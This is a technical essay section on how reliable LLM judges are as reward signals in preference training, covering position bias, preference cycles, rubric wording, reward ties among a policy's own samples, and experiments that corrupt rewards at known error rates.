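A judge can be much more consistent when asked the same question again than when the two options are swapped. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of judges that compare edited images, the model qwen3.5 changed its choice on 10.5 percent of pairs when asked again and on 60.9 percent when the images were swapped.

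Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare 29 pairs of similarly good responses, 50 times each. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the majority verdict on the same pair. The order of the responses varied at random between calls, so position may explain some of the disagreement. It took 11 calls for the majority to match the 50-call majority 95 percent of the time, and more than 50 for the least stable half of the pairs. A judge with only a slight preference needs many calls to show it reliably. If it picks response A 55 percent of the time, a majority of 11 verdicts favours A only 63 percent of the time.

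Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable word at each step, cut the disagreement from 13.3 to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9 to 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. This mostly hides the judge's uncertainty, because a judge that gives A a probability of 0.53 will pick A nearly every time, just as it would if the probability were 0.99. *Reliability without Validity* used this setting for all its tests. Its most repeatable judge, Qwen 3 8B, had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, but it chose the answer in the same position in 69 percent of its verdicts.

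That study measures position bias by how far the first position's share of wins is from one half, which can miss many reversals. Let $a$ be the share of pairs for which, in both orders, the judge picks whichever response is shown first, and let $b$ be the share for which it picks whichever is shown second. The first position then wins $\tfrac12+\tfrac12(a-b)$ of the verdicts, and the reversal rate is $a+b$. If $a=b=0.2$, the measured bias is zero, but 40 percent of pairs reverse.

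The size and direction of position bias also depend on the material. In *Reliability without Validity*, GPT-4o-mini reversed its verdict on 12.7 percent of pairs from MT-Bench and 38.0 percent from JudgeBench. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that the same model reversed on 78.7 percent of pairs in one set of long texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 had little position bias on MT-Bench. But when it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose the summary shown second in both orders in 794 cases and the summary shown first in both orders in only one.

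### When more than half the pairs reverse

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four older open-weight families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each judged every pairing of the four families' responses to 194 prompts, in both orders, and together they made 9,312 judgments. Judges reversed their choice on 55.4 percent of pairs when the order was swapped. The rate was 78.8 percent for Gemma, 53.4 for Yi, 47.3 for Llama and 42.1 for Qwen.

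Independent noise can't produce a rate above half. Suppose a judge picks its preferred response with probability $p$ in each order, independently. The two verdicts conflict if exactly one of them goes to the preferred response, which has probability

$$2p(1-p)\le \tfrac12$$

The maximum is one half, at $p=0.5$, where the judge is choosing at random. Mixing easy and hard pairs can't push the rate above one half, because it averages rates that are each at or below that. A higher rate means that the swap itself changes the choice. Gemma's rate is far above one half, while Yi's, measured on 1,164 pairs, is only about two standard errors above it.

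The reversal rate alone can't show whether noise or position explains the results for Llama and Qwen, which are below the limit. Across all four families, however, the first response won 77.8 percent of verdicts, so $a-b$ is about 0.556, almost the same as the reversal rate $a+b$ of 0.554. Apart from the small effect of ties, $b$ must therefore be close to zero for every family. Noise would have produced as many reversals towards the second position as towards the first, so position probably explains most of the reversals for Llama and Qwen too.

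Gemma's consistency on 21 percent of pairs may be due to chance. If it picks the first response 88 percent of the time regardless of content, that many pairs would be consistent anyway, and their winners would be random. Gemma might instead judge those pairs on content and follow position on the rest. Asking again in the same order would help to separate these explanations, because Gemma would often change its choice only if the first were true.

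Averaging a judge's verdicts over both orders of the responses cancels a pure position effect but leaves other biases in place. Awuni and colleagues found that, even after averaging, responses received 55.1 percent of the available support from judges in their own model family and 48.3 percent from other judges. This family bias should largely cancel when the same policy wrote both responses, but a preference for length or confident prose would not.

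### Consistent errors in stronger judges

More capable judges tend to be less affected by the order of the answers. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five models compare answers to multiple-choice questions about long texts. The more capable models judged more accurately and changed their choice less often when the answers were swapped. Among newer models, *Reliability without Validity* found almost no position bias in Claude Opus 4.6, whose rate of choosing the first answer was within half a percentage point of 50%. The rates for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 were 8 to 9 points away from 50%, although the study had switched off their reasoning.

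Judges usually reverse their verdicts more often on harder pairs. The median reversal rate in the same study rose from 9 percent on MT-Bench to 17 percent on JudgeBench. But the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by about two fifths, which fits their high accuracy on JudgeBench.

But the stronger judges in Mahbub and Feng's study, the three larger models, also made more of one consistent error, often choosing their own answer when it was wrong. DeepSeek-V3 judged itself the winner in 73 percent of its comparisons with other models, while by the answer key it won 66 percent. The study had already removed every verdict that changed with the order of the answers, so a swap test would have found none of these errors.

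Training a judge to be consistent can turn unstable errors into stable ones. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, trained a judge with 7 billion parameters using GRPO. For each pair, the judge wrote 16 verdicts in each order, and its rewards depended on comparisons across all 32 as well as within each order. The paper counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders. These are the results on JudgeBench's 350 pairs:

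| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 172 | 199 |
| Wrong in both orders | 69 | 85 |
| Choice reversed | 109 | 66 |
| Accuracy of a single verdict | 64.7% | 66.3% |

The paper's accuracy measure rose by almost 8 percentage points, but the accuracy of a single verdict rose by 1.6 points. The number of pairs with consistent verdicts grew by 43, including 16 more errors. A pipeline that discards pairs on which the judge reverses its verdict would still keep every consistent error. About 30 percent of the labels it kept would be wrong, both before and after this training.

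### Preference cycles

With three or more responses to a prompt, a developer can also check whether the judge's verdicts fit a ranking. No ranking fits if the verdicts form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the share of prompts with at least one cycle the *cycle incidence rate*. On RewardBench 2, with four responses per prompt, they measured a rate of 5.0 percent for GPT-5.2 and 8.2 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2. A judge that tossed a coin for each of the six comparisons would produce cycles for 62.5 percent of prompts, because only 24 of the 64 possible sets of verdicts fit a ranking.

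A judge can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The chance of finding at least one such three-way cycle depends heavily on how many responses the judge compares. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* found average violation rates of only 0.8 to 4.1 percent, yet 33 to 67 percent of documents had at least one cycle, because each document had many summaries to compare.

A low cycle rate is weak evidence of accuracy. A judge that always picks the longer response, for example, never produces a cycle. Cycle rates also don't capture errors between neighbours in the ranking, which are the errors a judge is most likely to make. Suppose the true ranking is A, B, C, D and exactly one of the six verdicts is wrong. If the judge reverses two neighbours, such as B and C, its verdicts still form a consistent ranking, A, C, B, D. Only an error on A and C, B and D, or A and D creates a cycle.

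When Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B four prompts, accuracy and cycles rose together. The last two columns show Arena-Hard scores for two policies trained with each prompt, one using win rates as rewards and the other using rewards computed after removing cycles. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult requests, and GPT-4.1 judged the responses.

| Judge prompt | Cycle rate | Accuracy | Policy, win rates | Policy, cycles removed |
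|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed weighted criteria | 6.7% | 85.7% | 50.6 | 51.8 |
| Ranked criteria, avoid ties | 5.7% | 82.0% | 50.2 | 51.4 |
| Ranked criteria, prefer ties | 2.3% | 76.8% | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| Short, avoid ties | 6.3% | 84.2% | 51.2 | 52.9 |

The two prompts with ranked criteria list the same criteria but differ in how readily the judge should declare a tie. More ties leave fewer verdicts that could form a cycle. They may also lower the measured accuracy, because the paper's pseudocode counts a tie as an error. According to a caption, however, the figures exclude ties.

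The method for removing cycles builds a ranking from the pairwise verdicts. Among the responses not yet ranked, it puts any with no losses at the front and any with no wins at the back. If there are none, it puts the response with the highest wins minus losses at the front. It then deletes every verdict that contradicts the ranking and sets each response's reward to its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. GRPO uses these rewards as usual.

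If the one error in the four-response example is that D beats A, then A and B have two wins each and C and D have one each, so win rates can't separate A from B or C from D. The method also has to choose between A and B for first place. If it picks A, it arrives at A, B, C, D, the only ranking that contradicts just one verdict. Deleting D's win then gives rewards of 2, 1, −1 and −2, which is the right order. If the error is instead that C beats A, then A, B and C have identical records. The method must break the cycle arbitrarily, and GRPO trains on the result as if it were a real ranking. The same happens with B, C and D if D beats B. In both cases, three rankings each contradict just one verdict, so the verdicts don't determine which is right.

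Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 1,000 prompts, with five runs per method. The model scored 51.6 on Arena-Hard when trained with win rates and 52.9 when cycles were removed, with standard deviations of about 1. HodgeRank, an older method that fits scores to all the verdicts by least squares, reached 52.5, too close to 52.9 to show which method is better. In the table above, what appears to be the same set-up scored 50.6 and 51.8. The gain there is similar, but both scores are about a point lower, a difference almost as large as the gain itself. The improvement on MT-Bench was clearer, from 7.58 to 8.06 out of 10 on the first turn. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the gain on Arena-Hard was only 0.6 points. All these scores came from other AI judges, so they don't establish that people would prefer the new responses.

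The method also assumes that cycles come from noise, which isn't always true. Suppose a judge prefers whichever response wins on at least two of three criteria. If it ranks the responses A > B > C on accuracy, B > C > A on brevity and C > A > B on coverage, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A without any noise. Deleting one of those verdicts would discard one of the judge's real preferences.

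Ties can conflict in a similar way. *TrustJudge*, by Wang, Song and colleagues, counts it as an inconsistency when a judge ties A with B and B with C but not A with C. A careful judge could do this if the differences between A and B and between B and C were each too small to notice but added up to a noticeable difference between A and C.

### Changing the written criteria

A judge's verdict also depends on how the developer words the prompt. Yagubyan gave two prompts with the same meaning to both OpenAI models, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. With 20 calls per prompt, some of the changes on close pairs could be noise.

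In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same written principles and asked which of two responses each principle favoured. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they chose the same response about 73 percent of the time. A single model agreed with itself on repeated runs 80.5 percent of the time. Switching models therefore added only about 7 or 8 points of disagreement to the 19.5 points found when rerunning the same model.

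Even with a fixed list of principles, the verdict depends on how the judge combines them. Clifford and colleagues compared a judge that read the whole list with a majority vote over separate verdicts on each principle. The two methods chose the same response on 73.4 percent of pairs. A list that includes both accuracy and brevity doesn't settle what to do when they conflict, so the judge has to decide how to weigh them.

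Long lists of rules can also make a judge overlook violations. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues asked judges whether a response broke a rule, first showing them that rule alone and then a whole ruleset. In one case, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the response suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw all 57 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave.

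Nearly all the contradictions went in this direction, and every judge became less consistent as the ruleset grew. Prompting the judges to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help, but training them and clarifying the rules did. The test doesn't show which verdict is right, since a judge might be too strict when it sees one rule alone. It also covers only single responses. If the same leniency affects comparisons between two responses, a judge with a long constitution could miss a violation that should have decided the pair, in both orders and on every repeat.

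## How informative judge labels are on policy-generated pairs

In online training, the difficulty of the judge's task depends on how much the policy's answers vary in quality. A judge that picks the labelled winner in 95 percent of JudgeBench pairs can still give mostly uninformative labels if the two answers it compares are usually about equally good.

### Why two samples are often close

Two samples from one policy differ only through chance in sampling. Suppose the true rewards of the policy's responses to one prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, on the Bradley-Terry scale. The difference between two responses then has standard deviation $\sqrt2\,s$. A win probability between 0.4 and 0.6 means a difference of less than 0.405 in either direction, so the share of pairs in that band is

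$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.405}{\sqrt2\,s}\right)-1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Spread of rewards for one prompt, $s$ | Pairs with a win probability between 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 43% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 11% |

Even a perfectly calibrated judge could therefore put a tenth or three quarters of the pairs in the uncertain band, depending only on the spread. The same spread limits training speed in the reward-variance theorem described earlier.

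The spread of reward scores differs between prompts. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 400 responses to each of two random prompts and scored them with a reward model. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.0042 for one prompt and 0.0097 for the other.

Prompt difficulty is one likely cause. If only correctness matters and the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, exactly one of two sampled responses is correct with probability $2p(1-p)$. This probability is 50 percent at $p=0.5$ but only 9.5 percent at $p=0.95$. At $p=0.95$, all eight responses in a group are correct 66 percent of the time. Very hard prompts also rarely produce pairs with one correct response, because nearly every response fails.

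Sampling temperature also affects how much the two responses in a pair differ. A temperature of $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the first word of a response commits it to one of two approaches, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at $T=1$. Two samples then take different approaches 18 percent of the time. At $T=0.5$ this falls to 2 percent, and at $T=1.5$ it rises to about 30 percent. But two approaches can be equally good, so more variety doesn't guarantee a wider quality gap. Xiao and colleagues generated all their training responses at a temperature of 0.8, so their results don't show how large the effect of temperature is.

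A pipeline can widen the gap by sampling more responses and pairing the best with the worst. With normally distributed rewards, two random samples differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average, the best and worst of seven by 2.7, and the best and worst of 200 by 5.5. To test how much this helps, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 responses per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored them with the reward model, and trained separate policies with DPO on pairs taken from different points in the reward distribution. In the table, the preferred response is always about two standard deviations above the prompt's mean. The length-corrected win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares the policy's answers with a fixed model's.

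| Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation above the mean | 34.6% |
| At the mean | 47.8% |
| One below | 47.7% |
| Two below | 48.2% |
| Lowest of 200 | 42.6% |

A gap of one standard deviation, about the average for two random samples, gave a much worse policy than a gap of two, but gaps wider than two added almost nothing. Using the lowest-scoring response made the policy worse. Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting, since training on best-against-worst pairs reached the lowest loss without producing the best policy. The reward model differs from the AI judges discussed so far, but near-equal samples should cause the same problem for both. GRPO trains on every response in the group, so it can't avoid close pairs by selecting responses with a wider gap.

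Training can first widen the quality gap between a policy's outputs and then narrow it, because an untrained policy may fail at nearly everything and a well-trained one may succeed at nearly everything. Training can also make the outputs more alike. Yang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization*, trained Zephyr-7B over several rounds to prefer human-written answers to its own. After the first round, the log-probabilities of its outputs had nearly the same distribution from one round to the next. This shows that successive versions of the policy produced similar outputs, but not that two samples from the same version were similar.

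### Convergence in self-rewarding training

The evidence for shrinking gaps is more direct in self-rewarding training, where the policy also acts as the judge. The policy writes several responses to each prompt and scores them, DPO trains it on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, and the new policy repeats the process. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) followed Llama-3.1-8B through four rounds, using GPT-4o-mini to score the chosen and rejected responses in each round so that changes in the policy's own judging wouldn't affect the comparison. The average score gap shrank to a ninth of what it had been, and the model's internal representations of the two responses became more similar. Since these were the best and worst of several samples, random pairs would have been even closer.

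A shrinking gap isn't a failure in itself. It can mean that the policy's worst answers have caught up with its best. The trouble is that further training then has little to work with. Wang and colleagues argue this from the gradient of the DPO loss,

$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

where $m$ is the reward margin. The factor $1-\sigma(m)$ is always between 0 and 1. If $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the internal representations that produce the two responses, they prove that the length of the bracket is at most

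$$C\,\lVert h_w-h_l\rVert$$

for some finite $C$ that depends on the pair. As the representations converge, the gradient goes to zero. The extreme case is easy to check: if the two responses are identical, the two terms in the bracket cancel exactly.

The argument is weaker for responses that are merely similar, because it requires $C$ to stay bounded as the representations converge. The theorem is also about distance, whereas the team measured cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the vectors. And a small gradient needn't stop training, because common optimisers such as Adam rescale small gradients. They also rescale the effect of wrong labels, so a policy trained on near-identical pairs may keep changing, but mostly in response to judge errors.

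To fix this, Wang and colleagues also sample responses from the initial model and use the lowest-scoring one as the rejected response if it scores below the current policy's worst. They train a temporary "future" model on these pairs, sample from it, and use its best response as the chosen one if it beats the current policy's best. The current policy then trains on the resulting pairs. Each round takes about twice the compute of ordinary self-rewarding, so they compared two rounds of the new method with four of the old. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 29.4 percent with the new method and 19.7 percent with the old one. Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.4 on Arena-Hard with the new method and 21.5 with the old one.

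These gains are large, but the wider gap may explain only part of them, because the method also gives the policy better responses to imitate. The wider gap makes the labels more reliable by making the comparisons easier, without improving the judge. An answer from the initial model may also contain mistakes that the current policy no longer makes, in which case a correct label teaches the policy little.

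### How often rewards tie

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, measured ties during GRPO training. They trained two small policies on open-ended medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric of weighted criteria. A judge decided whether a response met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share met. The policies wrote eight responses per question, which form 28 pairs.

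The *reward tie rate* is the average share of those pairs in which both responses get the same reward. The *group uniformity rate* is the share of groups in which all eight responses do. Suppose six responses get 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0. The six form 15 tied pairs, so the tie rate is 15/28, or 54 percent, but the group isn't uniform. GRPO gives the six tied responses an advantage of +0.47 each, and the other two −0.28 and −2.56. The policy can't learn from these rewards which of the six is best, but it still learns to avoid the response that scored zero. It would learn nothing from the group only if all eight rewards were equal.

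Each cell of the table gives the tie rate, then the uniformity rate, in percent. Both rates are for true/false verdicts over the first 80 training steps of one run per setting. The first three formats use a separate judge call for each criterion.

| Policy | Judge | Field | Critique, then verdict | Verdict only | Verdict, then critique | All criteria in one call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Medicine | 36.3 / 7.3 | 40.4 / 9.5 | 43.7 / 12.6 | 39.4 / 8.3 |
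| | | Science | 32.5 / 4.7 | 35.8 / 7.7 | 33.9 / 5.6 | 57.0 / 25.3 |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | Medicine | 30.8 / 4.4 | 30.4 / 4.4 | 29.8 / 4.2 | 31.8 / 5.2 |
| | | Science | 32.8 / 6.4 | 30.0 / 5.0 | 27.8 / 3.6 | 32.7 / 6.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Medicine | 38.0 / 8.4 | 44.5 / 12.6 | 45.5 / 14.2 | 41.4 / 10.4 |
| | | Science | 26.3 / 2.6 | 38.5 / 10.3 | 33.6 / 5.9 | 63.6 / 33.8 |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | Medicine | 34.8 / 6.2 | 69.4 / 38.8 | 36.2 / 8.4 | 35.9 / 6.9 |
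| | | Science | 28.9 / 4.3 | 35.2 / 12.0 | 30.6 / 4.7 | 35.9 / 7.6 |

When the judge used the usual format, a critique followed by a verdict, 26 to 38 percent of pairs tied and 3 to 8 percent of groups were uniform. Other formats raised these figures to as much as 69 and 39 percent. When Qwen2.5-3B judged Qwen3-1.7B's answers to science questions, asking about all the criteria in one call raised the tie rate from 26 to 64 percent. The policy and the questions were the same at the start, so the tie rate depends on the judge's format as much as on how close the responses are.

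Two quite different responses can also tie. If a rubric has four equally weighted criteria and each response meets each one independently with probability 0.7, 30 percent of pairs will tie. With ten criteria, 19 percent will. In many of these ties, each response meets a criterion that the other misses. Conversely, a pair scored 0.80 and 0.81 doesn't count as a tie, even if the difference is judge noise.

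Two other studies recorded how often a judge failed to distinguish between a policy's own outputs. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026), judges assessed attempts at a landing game. In *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a judge scored a policy's reasoning about coding problems.

| Study | Judge and format | Policy's task | Measure | Share | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
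| Yu | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scores from 0 to 10 | Landing game | Tied pairs | 47% | 6,792 pairs |
| Yu | Gemini 3.5 Flash, scores from 0 to 10 | Landing game | Tied pairs | 50% | 6,792 pairs |
| Yu | Gemini 3.5 Flash, ranking | Landing game | Tied pairs | 2.7% | 6,792 pairs |
| Han and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, rubric score | Reasoning for code | Responses with the top score | 95.5% | 600 responses |

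None of the three studies reports how often the judge's probability falls within a stated range. They count only exact ties, so their figures leave out pairs that the judge scored almost equally. An average would be meaningless because tie rates range from 3 to 69 percent across different judges, formats and tasks. A developer who wants to know the share of probabilities within a given range for a particular pipeline has to measure it there.

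### True/false verdicts and ratings

To reduce ties, Zhang and colleagues replaced true-or-false verdicts with a rating from 0 to 10 for each criterion. Ties became rarer in all eight settings, and uniform groups became rarer in seven. They then compared the trained policies on two test sets per field, using the larger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader.

Policies trained on ratings had the higher average score in 10 of 16 comparisons. If the format made no difference and the comparisons were independent, a result at least this good would occur 23 percent of the time. Policies trained on ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, but in only three of eight with Qwen2.5-3B. With a larger policy, Qwen2.5-7B, training on ratings gave the higher score in three of four comparisons.

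Ratings didn't consistently improve the judgments. Zhang and colleagues compared both formats with the combined verdicts of three stronger models. Ratings made GPT-OSS-20B less accurate in all four of its settings and Qwen2.5-3B more accurate in three of four. With ratings, the critique also matched the verdict less often in seven of the eight settings.

Ratings looked more stable than true/false verdicts when the judge repeated them, but the agreement measure favours ratings. It counts a one-point change as 90 percent agreement and a reversed true/false verdict as zero. On a borderline criterion, a judge that returns true half the time, at random, agrees with itself in 50 percent of repeated pairs. If it picks at random between ratings of 4 and 6, its measured agreement averages 90 percent, although it is just as evenly split between two answers.

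Zhang and colleagues suggest that ratings help because they produce fewer ties, but their other results count against such a simple link. When Qwen2.5-3B gave its verdict before its critique instead of after, ties became more common in all four settings, yet the resulting policies scored higher in all eight comparisons. One possible reason is that a weak judge's critique contains mistakes that sway its verdict, so some of the distinctions it draws after a critique are false, and false distinctions are worse than ties.

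Results from the most extreme setting also suggest that a high tie rate is weak evidence that training will go badly. When GPT-OSS-20B gave only verdicts on Qwen3-1.7B's medical answers, 39 percent of groups were uniform, compared with 6 percent when it wrote a critique first. The trained policies scored almost the same, at 0.262 and 0.261 on one test set and 0.323 and 0.321 on the other. The tie rates come from a single run, which may have been unusual, while the scores are averages over several.

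### When nearly every response gets full marks

Han and colleagues found that one judge barely distinguished between responses. They trained a policy to write reasoning that a second, frozen model turned into code. Half of the reward depended on whether the code passed its tests. The other half was a quality score for the reasoning multiplied by the reasoning's *uplift*, the change in the second model's success rate when it had the reasoning. In one version, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct assigned the quality score using a written rubric. It gave the top score to 573 of 600 samples.

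If samples for the same prompt are independent, at least 91 percent of pairs would tie on quality ($0.955^2$), and at least 69 percent of groups of eight would get eight top scores ($0.955^8$). Both shares are higher if the lower scores cluster on a few prompts.

A lemma in the same paper shows that GRPO's advantages don't change when the same score is added to the reward of every response to a prompt. If each reward is $r_i=c+s_i$, where $c$ is that shared score, the group mean rises by $c$, so the standard deviation and each response's distance from the mean are the same as for $s_i$ alone. If a constant judge score is the whole reward, every $s_i$ is zero and so is every advantage. If a developer adds the constant score to a test result, the test result alone determines how the responses rank.

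If the judge gave every sample the same score, Han and colleagues' reward would still carry signal from the uplift and the test result. Policies trained with the prompted judge solved 51.5 percent of coding problems, compared with 52.3 percent for those trained on test results alone and 54.9 percent for those trained with a purpose-built reward model in place of the judge. The team had trained that reward model to separate good reasoning from slightly flawed reasoning on the same problem, which is much closer to the task of comparing the policy's samples.

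An almost constant score can be worse than a constant one because GRPO scales up small gaps between scores. If a saturated judge gives seven responses 1.0 and, by chance, gives the eighth 0.99, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65.

### Judging near-ties when the outcome is known

Ties show how often a judge fails to separate two responses, but not whether it is right about the pairs it does separate. Checking that requires pairs from one policy with a known winner, which are easier to get in games than in conversation. Yu used LunarLander, a simulation where a program lands a small craft on a pad. The same policy made several attempts from the same starting state. At 279 moments during these attempts, two judges read text descriptions of what each craft did from then on. The true winner was the attempt that went on to earn more reward from the simulation.

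| Judge | Score each attempt | Rank the group | Compare two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% |

These accuracies count a tie as half right. All three formats were close to chance when the true gap was small. When the gap was large, ranking and comparing were 10 to 15 points more accurate than scoring. Flash, the stronger judge, was worse at scoring because it used so little of the scale. It gave 731 of the 2,046 descriptions a 9 and another 274 a 0. Its rankings rarely tied and depended less on the order of the descriptions than Flash-Lite's did.

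The difference in information between Flash's scores and its rankings is larger than their accuracies suggest. Half of the pairs tied under the scores, so the scores must have been right on about 61 percent of the rest. By the squared-margin arithmetic used earlier, the scores for all 6,792 pairs carried about as much information as 150 perfect labels, while the rankings carried about as much as 690.

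Some of the judge's apparent errors come from the simulation. When one craft crashed and the other didn't, the rankings were essentially always right. When one came to rest and the other ran out of time, the rankings matched the reward only 62 to 66 percent of the time. In 76 percent of those timeouts, the craft was already standing still on both legs and missed the landing bonus only because its engines, which the judge's instructions didn't mention, were still firing slightly.

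Yu then trained policies on Flash-Lite's rankings, with the added requirement to land on the left half of the pad. In a check before training, the judge had picked the left-hand landing in 98 percent of left-against-right pairs. But in the first trial, every policy crashed in every attempt. Early in training, almost all the comparisons were between two crashes, which the check hadn't covered, so the 98 percent figure was a poor guide to the judge's accuracy on them. The descriptions also left out the speed of impact. After Yu added it, accuracy on clearly different crashes rose from 74 to 78 percent, but on nearly equal crashes it stayed at 53 percent. The policies then learned to favour the left side, but landed in only 27 percent of attempts, compared with 92 percent for policies trained on perfect comparisons.

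Errors on near-ties aren't necessarily harmful, though. As with the flipped labels above, a label that the judge reverses with probability $q$ keeps $1-2q$ of its average effect. If errors are concentrated where the true difference is small, clear comparisons keep almost their full weight and the near-ties average out. Yu tested this in ordinary LunarLander by corrupting about a quarter of perfect labels. The final score was 258 when the errors were only near ties and 70 when the same number were spread over all pairs, compared with 262 for clean labels. A version of the method that also learned to predict how good each state was scored about 260 with either kind of error.

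This reassurance holds only if the batch contains enough clear comparisons. When nearly every pair is a near-tie, as in the early crashes, the average update can still be in the right direction but tiny relative to the noise. The argument also requires that the judge's errors depend only on the size of the gap. For example, a judge that always preferred the longer flight among equally bad crashes would push the policy towards longer flights.

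### Clear pairs that judges get wrong

A label can be uninformative even when the two options are not close in quality. In *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, Liu, Che and colleagues (2026) studied Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which players build civilisations over many turns. They estimated how good most positions were by having the game's built-in players finish the game several times from each one, and took the rest from games their own policy played. They then asked GPT-5.6 Sol which of two positions would lead to the higher final score.

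The model agreed with the outcome on 67.8 percent of 3,592 pairs. On *scoreboard traps*, where the position with the higher current score ends up worse, it agreed on 48.9 percent, which is about chance. These traps arise in ordinary play. On a separate test set, with each pair judged in both orders, the model was right on 80.2 percent of ordinary pairs and 33.0 percent of traps. GPT-6 Astra was right on 81.8 and 34.3 percent. Warning the models that the current score can be misleading raised each model's accuracy on traps to only 37.8 percent.

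These errors reflect bias, because the judges mostly followed the visible score. Near-ties don't explain them, since the team had left out pairs whose outcomes were too close to call. A small judge trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's labels learned the same mistake and got 39.1 percent of traps right, compared with 61.0 percent when it was trained on actual outcomes.

Most of these comparisons were between positions from different games, so they were more like benchmark pairs than like two samples for one prompt. Liu and colleagues also measured how often traps occur when the trained policy plays several games from the same start. The table compares the two kinds of pair at the same turn.

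| Turn | Traps, same start | Traps, different starts |
|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 23.3% | 29.8% |
| 30–49 | 17.9% | 11.3% |
| 50–69 | 21.9% | 3.7% |
| 70–89 | 10.2% | 1.9% |
| 90–119 | 7.1% | 1.0% |

From turn 30 onwards, the current score misled more often when both games had the same start. A lucky start raises both the current and the final score, so the current score is a good guide when comparing games with different starts. When the start is the same, neither game has that advantage over the other. Text could be similar, in that detail or fluency may be a fair guide to quality when comparing a strong model's answer with a weak one's, but a much worse guide when comparing two answers from the same policy. No judge labelled the same-start pairs, so this result is a reason to expect judges to be less accurate in training, but it doesn't measure their accuracy there.

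Game trajectories resemble chat responses in that one policy produces both members of a pair from the same starting point, and the judge has to spot what matters in a text. But a game has a final score, while people can reasonably disagree about which explanation of stale bread is better. The judge also sees a chat response in full but reads only a summary of a game, which can omit the deciding fact, as the first crash descriptions did. And the result of a Freeciv position depends on opponents and luck over dozens of later turns, so it is harder to predict than whether a short answer is correct. Games are probably most like long agent tasks, such as a change to a program that passes today's tests but causes trouble months later. For ordinary chat, the games are good evidence of how judges can fail on a policy's own outputs, but their error rates shouldn't be carried over.

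## What training experiments show about judge errors

The game studies measured how often judges are wrong, but not how much their errors worsen the trained policy. The most direct way to measure that effect is to take a reward known to be right, corrupt a chosen share of it, and train on the result.

### Random errors at a known rate

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied the effect of verifier errors when training models to program. Their main policy, Qwen3 8B, wrote 16 solutions to each of 374 short Python problems. They trained it with GRPO, rewarding each solution by the share of three unit tests it passed, but flipped some results from pass to fail or from fail to pass. They then scored the trained policies with the true tests on 90 other problems.

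In the main experiment, each error flipped the results for all 16 solutions to a problem at once. The второй column of the table is the factor $1/(1-2e)^2$ from the theory above. Each score is an average over three to six runs.

| Error rate | Labels needed in theory | Best score | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.900 | – |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 0.894 | −0.6 (−2.6 to 1.4) |
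| 20% | 2.8 times | 0.896 | −0.4 (−2.0 to 1.2) |
| 30% | 6.3 times | 0.880 | −2.1 (−3.7 to −0.4) |
| 40% | 25 times | 0.817 | −8.3 (−13.7 to −3.0) |
| 50% | no number is enough | 0.599 | −30.1 (−48.1 to −12.2) |

The untrained model scored 0.487, so even the policy trained with 50 percent errors improved. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the team added no errors to the reward's fixed penalty for responses without a code block.

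At a 30 percent error rate, a label is worth about a sixth of a perfect one, yet the policy lost only two points. Repetition probably explains much of why the loss was so small. Training used 48 problems per step for at least 260 steps, so each problem came up about 33 times, with new errors drawn each time. The chance that most of a problem's 33 appearances are corrupted is only about 1 percent at a 30 percent error rate, and about 12 percent at a 40 percent rate.

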